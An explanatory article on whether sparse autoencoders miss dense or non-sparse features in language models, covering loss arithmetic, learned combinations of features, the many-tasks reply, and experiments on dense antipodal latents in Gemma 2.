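# Do sparse autoencoders miss features that are not sparse enough, and what does end-to-end training fix?

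## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it assume?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. An SAE rewrites each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

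The method spread quickly after 2023, and much of the criticism concerns its assumption that only a few parts are active at a time. If a network uses some variable on a third of the text it processes, a method that penalizes every active part may miss that variable or spread it across several parts. Critics also argue that SAEs cut continuous quantities into artificial pieces. One proposed remedy is end-to-end training, which trains the SAE to preserve the larger network's output rather than to copy its internal state as closely as possible.

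### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, SAE researchers often work on the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum that starts as the token's own vector. Each layer reads from the sum and adds its output to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but the paper estimates that the first half of a 50-layer transformer has about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

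A feature here means a variable that the network represents and may use, such as whether the text is in French. Networks rarely represent each feature with its own neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two on-or-off features stored in one number. The network adds 1 when feature A is on and subtracts 1 when feature B is on, so a positive number is read as A and a negative number as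 B. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero.

If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, the cancellation happens with probability $p^2$. The total squared error is $2p^2$, against $p$ for a network that stores A properly and always treats B as absent. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. But the share of each feature's variance that the reader recovers, $1 - p/(1-p)$, falls quickly as $p$ rises, from about 99% when the features are on 1% of the time to 57% at 30% and zero at 50%.

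In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, the networks stored more of them. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Making one of the five more frequent pushed the other directions away from it.

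That last result matters for the dispute because superposition gives a good reason to expect crowded features to be sparse, but no reason to expect all features to be. A network could give a frequently active feature a dimension more or less of its own while many rare features share the others.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If a layer holds more features than dimensions, many different combinations of directions add up to the same activation vector, so it is impossible to tell from the vector alone which combination is right. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that the problem can be solved only by assuming that few features are active at once. SAE training builds in that assumption.

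It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$W_e$ and $W_d$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one unit of the SAE, called a latent. Each column $d_i$ of $W_d$ is the direction of latent $i$, and the columns together form the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

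Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small, averaged over many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error is lower when the autoencoder copies its input more accurately. The sum is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Every direction must have length one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that training could otherwise lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latents to match.

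In a two-dimensional example with the offsets at zero and $\lambda = 1$, the dictionary holds $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation vector is $(3, 4)$. Latent values of 3, 4 and 0 reproduce the vector exactly. So do values of 0, 0 and 5, because $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$. The squared error is zero both times, but the penalty is 7 for the first set and 5 for the second, so the second set has the lower loss. If the network had stored two separate features with values 3 and 4, minimising the loss would select the wrong latent values.

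The penalty also makes the winning latent too small, a bias researchers call shrinkage. Lowering the latent from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but cuts the penalty by 0.5, so the total loss drops from 5 to 4.75.

The encoder can also introduce errors. Suppose its rows are $(1, -1)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. For the vector $(3, 4)$ it computes scores of −1, −2 and 5, and ReLU correctly leaves only the 5. For $(2, 0)$ the scores are 2, −4 and 1.2. The first latent alone would reproduce this vector, but the third is also active, so the reconstruction is $(2.72, 0.96)$. An offset of −1.2 on the third latent would prevent this error, but it would also reduce that latent's correct value for $(3, 4)$ from 5 to 3.8.

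Two other designs avoid this by replacing the L1 penalty. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on squared error. Makhzani and Frey proposed it in 2013, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) scaled it up for language models at OpenAI. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own learned threshold. It leaves any score above the threshold unchanged and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size. In the example, TopK with $k = 1$ handles both vectors correctly, and so does JumpReLU if the third latent's threshold is between 1.2 and 5. Both designs remove the pressure to shrink latents but still limit how many can be active.

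### Latents, features and the usual measurements

Papers on SAEs often use "feature" both for what the network represents and for what the SAE learns. Cunningham and colleagues used separate notation for the network's unknown features and the dictionary directions the SAE learns, and hoped that each network feature would have a close match among the learned directions. Low reconstruction error does not guarantee such a match. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the dictionary has more latents than there are features, some solutions reach zero reconstruction error in a simplified version of the loss without recovering any true features. The paper also gives an example on synthetic data, where the true features were known.

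In practice, latents tend to match features only approximately. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The latent did not activate on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent did.

The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. In Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, densities typically ranged from one token in a million to one in a thousand. A latent is commonly called dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that less than 0.06% of the latents were dense, or fewer than 80 out of about 131,000, in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

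L0 is the average number of latents active per token. It equals the sum of the latents' densities, so one latent that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 500 latents that are each active on one token in a thousand. Eighty latents that are each active on 10% of tokens add eight to L0.

Some latents stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their SAEs died. Even in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, only 7% died when they initialized the encoder better and added a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct.

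Researchers test whether a reconstruction keeps the information the network uses by substituting it for the original activation vector, running the remaining layers, and measuring how much worse the network predicts the text. They usually measure prediction error with cross-entropy, which is high when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. The cross-entropy increase is the cross-entropy with the reconstruction minus the cross-entropy with the original vector.

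The choice of scale can make an SAE look better than it is. When Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older scale that uses setting the activations to zero as its baseline. Zeroing the residual stream harms prediction so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

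### What the method takes for granted

According to Tang and colleagues, SAEs assume that each activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature. They also assume that the weights are never negative and that each feature's weight is zero on at least some minimum share of inputs.

A single direction with a single weight suits a variable that is present to a greater or lesser degree, but it suits a position on a circle much less well. Researchers have reported circular, two-dimensional representations of days and months in language models. Shi and colleagues call that interpretation contested, since correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into one layer can also produce a circle. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, however, treats the claim that all features are one-dimensional as refuted. It also lists feature splitting,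 in which several narrower latents replace one as the dictionary grows, as one sign that sparsity is an imperfect guide to what people can interpret.

Because its weights are non-negative, a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, showed that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all impose this constraint, and argued that it splits two-way concepts such as male and female into separate latents. According to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each such axis then takes up twice the dictionary space. Zhu and colleagues instead keep the latents with the largest absolute values, positive or negative, which improved reconstruction in their tests on four language models. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), signed latents cut the error by 30 to 40% on synthetic data but did worse than TopK on activations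 from both of the real models tested, possibly because of differences in training. It therefore remains unclear how much harm the non-negativity constraint does in practice.

Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for assuming sparsity: many variables in the world are rarely relevant, and superposition works only if features are rarely active. Neither reason establishes how rarely features must be active. The approximation behind Tang and colleagues' theoretical results requires each of $n$ features to be active on at most one input in $n$. At that density, inputs have at most one active feature on average, whereas Gao and colleagues ran SAEs with 32 or 128 active latents per token.

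The dispute over SAEs is mainly about the sparsity assumption. The second point of dispute is the assumption that features are one-dimensional, which is the one the complaint about continuous quantities concerns. Allowing negative weights would not settle either dispute. A signed latent still uses part of the sparsity budget on every token where it is nonzero, and a latent representing a variable that takes some value on every token would be active all the time.

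End-to-end training changes the reconstruction term of the loss but keeps the penalty on active latents. Bricken and colleagues noted in 2023 that their loss does not use a direction's effect on the network's output. They saw this as an advantage, because those effects could then serve as an independent check on the latents. End-to-end training gives up some of that independence by including the output in the loss.

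## Why might training hide a feature that is active much of the time?

A dense feature adds to the sparsity penalty on every token where it is active, but its latent also lowers the reconstruction error on each of those tokens. For a feature on its own, the two effects grow together, so the penalty alone is an incomplete explanation of why training might drop the feature. A stronger argument concerns features that are active at the same time.

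### A dense feature on its own

Suppose a feature has size $s$ whenever it is active, and its direction is at right angles to all the others. If its latent takes the value $a$, this feature's share of the loss on such a token is

$$(s - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

As long as $s$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, the loss is smallest at $a = s - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda s - \lambda^2/4$. Without a latent for the feature, the loss would be $s^2$. The latent therefore saves

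$$s^2 - \lambda s + \frac{\lambda^2}{4} = \left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

on each token where the feature is active. Density appears in neither the best value nor the saving. It only determines how often the saving occurs. With $s = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the latent settles at 1.5 and saves 2.25 per active token. Averaged over all tokens, that is 0.0225 for a feature with a density of 1% and 1.125 for one with a density of 50%. If the dictionary had room for only one of the two, the loss would be lower with the dense one.

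Training can hide a weak feature, because the best value for its latent is zero when $s$ is $\lambda/2$ or less, however often the feature is active. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, derived the same threshold and tested the reasoning on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. After training SAEs with the L1 penalty, they removed the penalty, froze the encoder, and let the decoder and a scale factor for each latent adjust. The formula implies that weak latents grow by the largest factor and that density makes no difference. Weak latents did grow more, but so did frequent ones, with a correlation of 0.79 between the logarithm of a latent's density and its growth.

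So the simple version is partly right, at least under L1. The derivation assumes that features barely interfere with one another, which is least likely for a latent that is active on much of the text, since it shares its tokens with many others. But the latents in this experiment were present, and their activations were too small. Adjusting the scale factors and offsets alone recovered 16% of the performance that the model lost when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations.

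The penalty that JumpReLU uses adds a fixed $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, so a latent lowers the loss by $s^2 - \lambda$ per active token, again regardless of its density. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the general point in research notes from March 2025 that a penalty on L0 depends only on the latents' total density, not on how it is distributed among them. They thought this was why dense latents appear at all, since the penalty does too little to prevent one that reduces the error.

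Removing dense latents required a second penalty term that grows with the square of each latent's density. If the two terms are equal at a density of 10%, a latent that is active on half of all tokens is penalised about six times as much per active token as a very rare one. SAEs trained with this penalty had almost no dense latents and only slightly worse reconstructions. The claim that training over-penalises dense features is accurate for this modified penalty, but not for the standard ones.

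Under TopK, a feature that is always active with size 1 takes one of the $k$ places on tokens where fewer than $k$ other features are larger than 1, and is dropped on the rest. A weak dense feature may therefore be missing on many tokens, but an equally weak rare feature would also be dropped on those tokens if it were active there.

### Features that are active together

The calculation gives a different result when several features are active on the same token. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made this argument in a December 2023 comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues. Nanda had asked him how to explain an SAE that has 16 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, if half of those latents are interpretable. Nanda thought this looked like clear evidence of superposition,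 because the network would have eight times as many interpretable directions as dimensions.

Bushnaq answered with a thought experiment about a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers determine from the text which animal to draw and summarise the result in fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from those variables alone and don't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty variables by hand to suit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none.

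Bushnaq guessed that an SAE trained on the second half would have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and that a larger one would add "fat giraffe". Each latent would be interpretable, and there could be far more latents than the network has dimensions. But the dictionary would not contain the fifty variables needed to understand how the network draws.

The penalty arithmetic supports his guess. Suppose each of the fifty variables is either 0 or 1, a giraffe has 25 of them on, and the variables' directions are unit vectors at right angles. With a separate latent for each variable, the giraffe activates 25 latents with a value of 1 each, so the sum in the L1 penalty and L0 are both 25. The 25 directions add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{25} = 5$. A single latent pointing along that vector reproduces it exactly with a value of 5, which reduces the sum to 5 and L0 to 1.

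Changing $\lambda$ does not help. A smaller $\lambda$ narrows the gap between the two losses but never reverses it. A larger $\lambda$ is worse for the separate latents. At $\lambda = 2$, the best value for each of them is zero, while the giraffe latent is still active with a value of 4. JumpReLU favors the giraffe latent even more strongly, because its penalty is 25 times smaller for the giraffe latent than for the separate latents, compared with 5 times smaller under L1.

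The single-latent solution needs a separate latent for every combination. Fifty variables with 25 on can form about 126 trillion combinations, far more than any dictionary could hold. The solution works only because people ask for a limited number of animals.

This bears on the more general claim in Bushnaq's comment, which is that good summary variables are free to occur in any combination. His example was temperature and volume, which together describe a gas well because neither gives away the other. Sparse variables are partly redundant by comparison. If "giraffe" is on, "elephant" is almost certainly off, and a network could save space by compressing the two into something more general. He concluded that SAEs are almost designed to miss the variables that a network which generalises well would use. (He gave a second example, in which "tree" and "size" are continuous quantities, that raises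 a separate problem.)

However, SAE training depends only on the combinations of variables that occur in the data. If every combination occurred, the dictionary would have too few latents to give each one its own, and separate latents for the variables would have lower loss. The argument therefore applies only when the network can combine the variables freely, as the unicorn shows, but few of the combinations occur in the data.

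A dense feature is easiest to hide when the rest of the content predicts it. Suppose a giraffe latent is active with a value of 5, and the network also represents an orthogonal variable of size 1 that is on for every giraffe. A separate latent for that variable would add 1 to both the L1 sum and L0. Tilting the giraffe latent's direction to include it adds only $\sqrt{26} - 5$, or about 0.1, to the L1 sum and nothing to L0. Hiding is hardest when the variable is independent of everything else. If it is on for half of the giraffes, half of the elephants and so on, the dictionary needs two versions of every animal latent to hide it. Ten such variables would require 1,024 versions of each.

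An SAE can learn combinations of variables in place of the variables themselves, even when the variables are independent, if there are few combinations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) describes a network that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could have one each for blue, red, square and circle, with two active on every input. It could also have one latent for each kind of object, with only one active on every input. Both dictionaries are the same size, so the sparser one has the lower loss. The combined dictionary is less favoured when there are more colours and shapes, because ten of each would need 100 combined latents but only 20 separate ones.

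### Do trained SAEs learn combinations?

Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested a case much like this one. They trained a tiny network to store two pairs of features in two dimensions. Every input contained one feature from each pair, like a colour and a shape, and all four combinations were equally common. They then used an L1 penalty to train SAEs on the network's activations. When the sizes of the two active features varied independently, the SAEs almost always learned the four combinations. A few SAEs with high learning rates and low penalties learned the separate features, but others trained with the same settings reached a lower loss by learning combinations.

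One commenter worked out why. For features of size $A$, the latents add up to $2A$ if they are separate and $\sqrt{2}A$ if they are combined. Another objected that the SAEs had not failed, because someone could have generated the same activations with the combinations as the true features, and the SAE's training data could not show which version was the original. Anders conceded this for a version of the experiment in which the two features were always equal in size.

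The objection is a good one, but the SAE still falls short as a tool for understanding the network. If the activations are compatible with both descriptions, we have to decide between them by looking at how later layers use the activations. In the colour-and-shape example, those layers use colour and shape. Chughtai and Bushnaq similarly distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in the vectors, from features of the model, which the model uses in its own computations. A standard SAE can at best find features of the activations.

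Learning combinations can also push other features out of the dictionary. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) describes an SAE with three latents and a network with three features, two of them common and often active together. The SAE might use two latents for the common features on their own and the third for the pair, and leave out the rare feature. If all three features have size 1, their directions are at right angles and $\lambda = 0.5$, a latent for the pair lowers the loss by about 0.23 each time the pair occurs. Leaving out the rare feature raises the loss by $(1 - 0.25)^2$, or about 0.56, each time that feature occurs. The SAE with the pair latent therefore has the lower loss when the pair occurs more than about 2.4 times as often as the rare feature.

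In this case the common features are still easy to find, but the rare one disappears. Till suggested that a wider dictionary might not bring it back. If the two common features occur in varying proportions, the loss may be lowest when the extra latents cover more of those proportions. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the rare feature harder to displace (at $\lambda = 0.1$ the pair would have to be 16 times as common to displace it), but it also makes the SAE less sparse.

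TopK SAEs can also have this problem. If $k = 1$ and two features of size 1 are active together, a latent for either one leaves a squared error of 1, while a latent for the combination leaves none, so squared error alone favors mixing them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low or too high, and learn the correct features only in between. They argue that L0 is too low in most SAEs in use.

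Chughtai and Bushnaq are less hopeful and doubt that adjusting the sparsity penalty would help. The two views may differ because they rest on different examples. Features that are merely correlated sometimes occur separately, and a latent for their combination reconstructs those inputs poorly. In the colour-and-shape example, however, no colour occurs without a shape. With $k = 2$, both dictionaries reproduce every input exactly, so minimising squared error favours neither.

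The argument so far is mostly about which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training may not find that dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on synthetic data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most runs, some features were active only when a particular partner feature was. In theory, the loss for such a pair is lowest when the SAE merges the two features. None of the 200 SAEs merged any pair by the paper's definition, and none recovered the full set of features.

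The SAEs' reconstructions were nearly perfect, but their latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features, and most pointed well away from all of those features. Doubling the training time at one setting changed almost nothing. These were plain L1 SAEs, without the usual measures against dead latents, so other designs may do better. In another test on synthetic data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features. The penalty arithmetic shows which solution the penalty favors, but it does not predict what a particular SAE will learn. An SAE can also miss features without replacing them with neat combinations.

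### The many-tasks reply

The best-known reply to Bushnaq came from the pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist in the same discussion, who accepted the argument for the animal-drawing network but denied that a language model is much like it. The drawing network does the same thing on every input and needs only fifty variables, whereas a language model can do a huge number of things but does roughly one of them on any given input.

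If each of these tasks has its own set of freely combining variables, as animal drawing does, a network could in principle give every variable of every task its own dimension. This would take far more dimensions than the activation vector has, and more than the number of latents in the SAE. It would also be wasteful, because most of the states it could express would never occur. Nostalgebraist's example of such a state specifies, all at once, the height of the animal in the current drawing, the mood of the verb in the current Latin sentence, a position partway through an expression in Rust code, and the politics of the author of an opinion piece.

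Superposition avoids this waste by letting different tasks share dimensions. The variables within a task can still combine freely, but they are sparse across all text because the task itself is rare. If there are 200 equally common tasks and the network does one at a time, a variable that is on for half of its own task has an overall density of 0.25%. On this view, an SAE needs to separate the tasks from one another, but the latents within each task can have any density.

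Whether training produces such an SAE depends on the balance between the sparsity penalty and the limited size of the dictionary. The penalty favours a latent for each combination, which nostalgebraist agreed is bad. The limited size favours a latent for each variable, because the other tasks need latents too. If each of 200 tasks has 50 variables and 1,000 combinations, representing every variable takes 10,000 latents and representing every combination takes 200,000. An SAE with 16,384 latents has room for all the variables but fewer than one in twelve of the combinations.

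Sam Marks, another researcher in the discussion, gave a smaller example. Suppose activations cluster around five points, $w$, $x$, $y$, $z$ and $y + z$, and the SAE can learn only two of them. Latents for $y$ and $z$ are the best choice, because together they also cover $y + z$.

A small dictionary does not guarantee that the SAE learns separate latents for the variables, however, because it can approximate combinations that have no latent of their own. Suppose an animal with 25 variables on has no latent but shares 20 of those variables with an animal that does. The other animal's latent can then reproduce part of the vector, with a loss of $25 - (4 - \lambda/2)^2$. Separate latents for the variables have a loss of $25(\lambda - \lambda^2/4)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the separate latents have the lower loss, 2.4 against 9.4. The losses are equal at $\lambda = 0.5$, and at $\lambda = 1$ the other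 animal's latent has the lower loss, 12.75 against 18.75. So a limited dictionary favors separate latents only if the penalty is small enough. A real SAE could also learn latents for the common animals and for some of the variables.

The reply also depends on how sparse tasks are. Nostalgebraist inferred that they are very sparse from the limited number of dimensions, from intuition about how many tasks natural text contains and how little they overlap, and from language models' ability to recall very obscure facts. These are reasonable grounds, but they don't measure how sparse tasks are.

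The reply may be right about most variables, but it does not cover those that the network uses in every task. A variable for position in the sentence, or one for the size of animals, houses and economies alike, is active much of the time across the whole text. One latent can represent such a variable for all tasks, so the size of the dictionary is no reason to leave it out. But the sparsity penalty still favours folding the variable into other latents wherever they predict its value.

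The other gap concerns very large dictionaries. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 would have room for 80,000 combinations in each of 200 tasks. Nostalgebraist said that an SAE with a single task and a big dictionary goes wrong in the way Bushnaq described, and a dictionary with room to spare for every task would be in much the same position. Increasing the size of an SAE usually improves its reconstructions, but it could therefore make the SAE worse at finding the variables that the network uses.

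The animal-drawing example also assumes that the later layers never use "giraffe". But a language model has to recall facts about giraffes, and the part of the network that does this could read the combined direction itself while another part reads size. A latent for "giraffe" would then match a real feature, and the problem would be that the dictionary leaves out "size".

### Four meanings of "missed"

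Critics who say that SAEs miss dense features may mean several different things, and evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

The SAE may leave the feature out of its reconstruction, in which case the information ends up in the reconstruction error. This can happen to a feature that is too weak to overcome the sparsity penalty or to rank among the $k$ largest activations, and to a rare feature that common combinations of features have displaced. Smith and colleagues found a sign of such a loss when they trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to detect harmful requests to a language model. On kinds of requests that were not in the training data, probes on the SAE's reconstructions did significantly worse than probes on the original residual stream. The reconstructions had lost some relevant information, though there is no evidence that it belonged to dense features.

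In Bushnaq's example, the reconstruction is perfect, but no single latent tracks furriness, which is spread over the giraffe latent, the bear latent and hundreds of others. Neither the squared error nor the cross-entropy increase can detect this, because both depend only on the sum of the latents' contributions. A researcher has to look for the variable directly, for example by checking how many latents it takes to recover it. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, a single latent could not even fit the training examples of harmful requests, while about 20 latents together could. This could mean that the feature was spread over many latents or that the network had no single feature for harmful intent, and Smith and colleagues left both possibilities open.

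A feature can also be split into two latents that point in opposite directions. Suppose a variable takes every value between 0 and 4 equally often. A single latent that covers the whole range has an average value of 2. The SAE can instead set the decoder's offset to represent a value of 2, and use one latent for values above 2 and an opposite one for values below. The two latents then have an average total of 1, so the L1 penalty is half as large, and L0 is no higher because only one of them is active at a time. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that dense latents in SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma models tend to come in such pairs. This is the mildest way to miss a feature, because the variable is easy to recover from the pair. But someone who examines the latents one at a time will see two latents that are each active on part of the text, instead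 of one variable that always has a value.

Finally, the SAE may have a latent for the feature that researchers dismiss as uninterpretable. They usually interpret a latent by reading the passages where it is most active, but this method works poorly for a latent that is active on a third of all text. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) treats latents that activate for many, possibly unrelated, patterns of tokens as uninformative. Sun and colleagues argue instead that many dense latents track something the network uses.

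Changing how SAEs are trained cannot correct this kind of mistake and could make it harder to notice. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether to remove dense latents, since some may represent meaningful directions that nobody has yet interpreted. They also suspected that their density penalty might split each dense latent into several latents that activate less often but are just as hard to interpret.

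## What do sparse autoencoders do with dense signals in real language models?

In one SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, roughly 100 of 16,384 latents are dense, and together they add at least 10 to L0. For some time it was unclear whether such latents reflect something in the network or whether SAE training produces them regardless.

### Removing the dense directions

To test this, Sun and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. They then took the directions of all the dense latents and removed from every activation vector the part in the subspace they span (all the vectors you can make by scaling and adding these directions). Finally, they trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of sparse latents.

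With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the SAE had far fewer dense latents after the dense subspace was removed than after the sparse one was. If training produced dense latents whatever the data, new ones would have appeared after either removal. Longer training did not get rid of dense latents, whose number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

This is good evidence that the activations contain a dense signal, but the control matched the number of latents and not the amount of variance, so removing the dense latents may simply have taken away more of the activation vector. The last layer is also unusual, since Gemma has more dense latents there than in its middle layers, and they point in different directions. And a signal can be present in the activations without affecting what the network does.

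The experiment tests the subspace as a whole, so it doesn't show that each dense latent matches a feature. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs with different random starting weights learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. We would expect this if several of the network's variables are active at once on most tokens. Tokens where only one feature is active help determine the direction of its latent, but dense features are rarely active alone. If two variables are active on every token, many pairs of directions in the same plane reconstruct them equally well with the same L0.

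### Opposite pairs

The opposite pairs that dense latents tend to form are called antipodal. To measure how common they are, Sun and colleagues gave each latent an antipodality score. If $e_i$ is latent $i$'s row of encoder weights and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, the score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A perfect partner has a cosine of −1 for both the encoder and the decoder, which gives a score of 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues looked for such duplicates and found none.

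Most latents with a density above 30% scored above 0.9, and the trend was the same in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two latents in a pair are never active on the same token, as expected if they cover opposite sides of a midpoint.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) works out when an SAE with an L1 penalty should form such pairs. In the simplest case, all the activation vectors lie on one line, so each is a number $x$. The decoder's offset $b$ is a point on that line, and the latents have to make up the distance from $b$ to $x$. Every direction has length one, so the latents must add up to at least $|x - b|$ for an exact reconstruction. One latent in each direction is always enough to reach this minimum, so adding a third for a cluster of unusually high values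 could not lower the total.

Whether the SAE needs both opposite latents depends on the offset $b$. When $\lambda$ is very small, the reconstruction is almost perfect and the best offset is the median of $x$, which minimizes the average distance $|x - b|$. If $x$ is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum, and one latent can represent all the other values because they lie above it. If $x$ is at its minimum less often, values lie on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents.

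For example, suppose $x$ is 0 on a fraction $q$ of tokens and otherwise equally likely to be 2 or 4. With the offset at 0, a single latent has an average value of $3(1 - q)$. With the offset at 2, one latent is active when $x$ is 4 and its partner when $x$ is 0, and their average values sum to $1 + q$. The two totals are equal at $q = 0.5$. The pair has the lower total below that point (1.3 against 2.1 at $q = 0.3$), and the single latent has the lower total above it (0.9 against 1.7 at $q = 0.7$).

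The threshold is the same for a larger $\lambda$, as long as it is still small compared with the gaps between values. Shrinkage makes a single latent fall short by $\lambda/2$ on every token where it is active. At the best offset the errors average to zero, so on tokens where $x$ is at its minimum the reconstruction must be too high by

$$\frac{1 - q}{q} \cdot \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

An opposite latent could correct this, but as with any weak feature, it lowers the loss only if the error is larger than $\lambda/2$, which happens exactly when $q$ is below one half. Dorrell also ran a simulation with ten latents available. Only two became active for a dense variable, and their values matched the formula.

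According to this result, an SAE splits a variable that is above its minimum more than half the time, a threshold well above the 10% that usually defines a dense latent. A feature that is active on 20% of tokens and zero otherwise should get a single latent. The result fits the finding that antipodality rises with density. It also explains why neither latent in an antipodal pair is active on more than half of all tokens, since at most half of the values lie on either side of the median.

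However, the derivation assumes an L1 penalty, and the Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU or TopK. With a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, activating one lowers the loss only if $x$ is more than $\sqrt{\lambda}$ from the offset. The best offset is therefore the point with the most values close to it. If the values follow a bell curve, that point is in the middle, so the latents again have to represent values on both sides.

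Pairs are unnecessary if activations can be negative, because a single signed latent can take the value $x - b$ on both sides of the offset. Its absolute value equals the pair's total, so a second latent would lower neither the L1 penalty nor L0. In a toy experiment with opposite features, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* found that a signed SAE with half as many latents as a standard one learned a single direction for each axis. Zhu and colleagues found a latent in a real language model that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

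Neither experiment looked at the dense pairs in Gemma, but replacing each pair with a single signed latent would probably leave the dictionary with fewer, denser latents. If one partner is active on 30% of tokens and the other on 40%, the signed latent would be active on 70%.

### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues studied what dense latents represent using Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They described six classes of dense latents and used an automated test to assign latents to each.

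| Class | Test | Where it is most common | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4 with the distance from a text boundary | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the whole text throughout | Correlation |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of changes under steering go the intended way | Middle layers | Intervention |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder weight lies in directions with little effect on token scores | Last layers | Intervention, for some latents |
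| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character | Last layer | Decoder weights |
| Meaningful word | Part of speech predicts activity with a score above 0.75 | Early layers | Correlation |
| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the first principal component | One pair per layer | Geometry |

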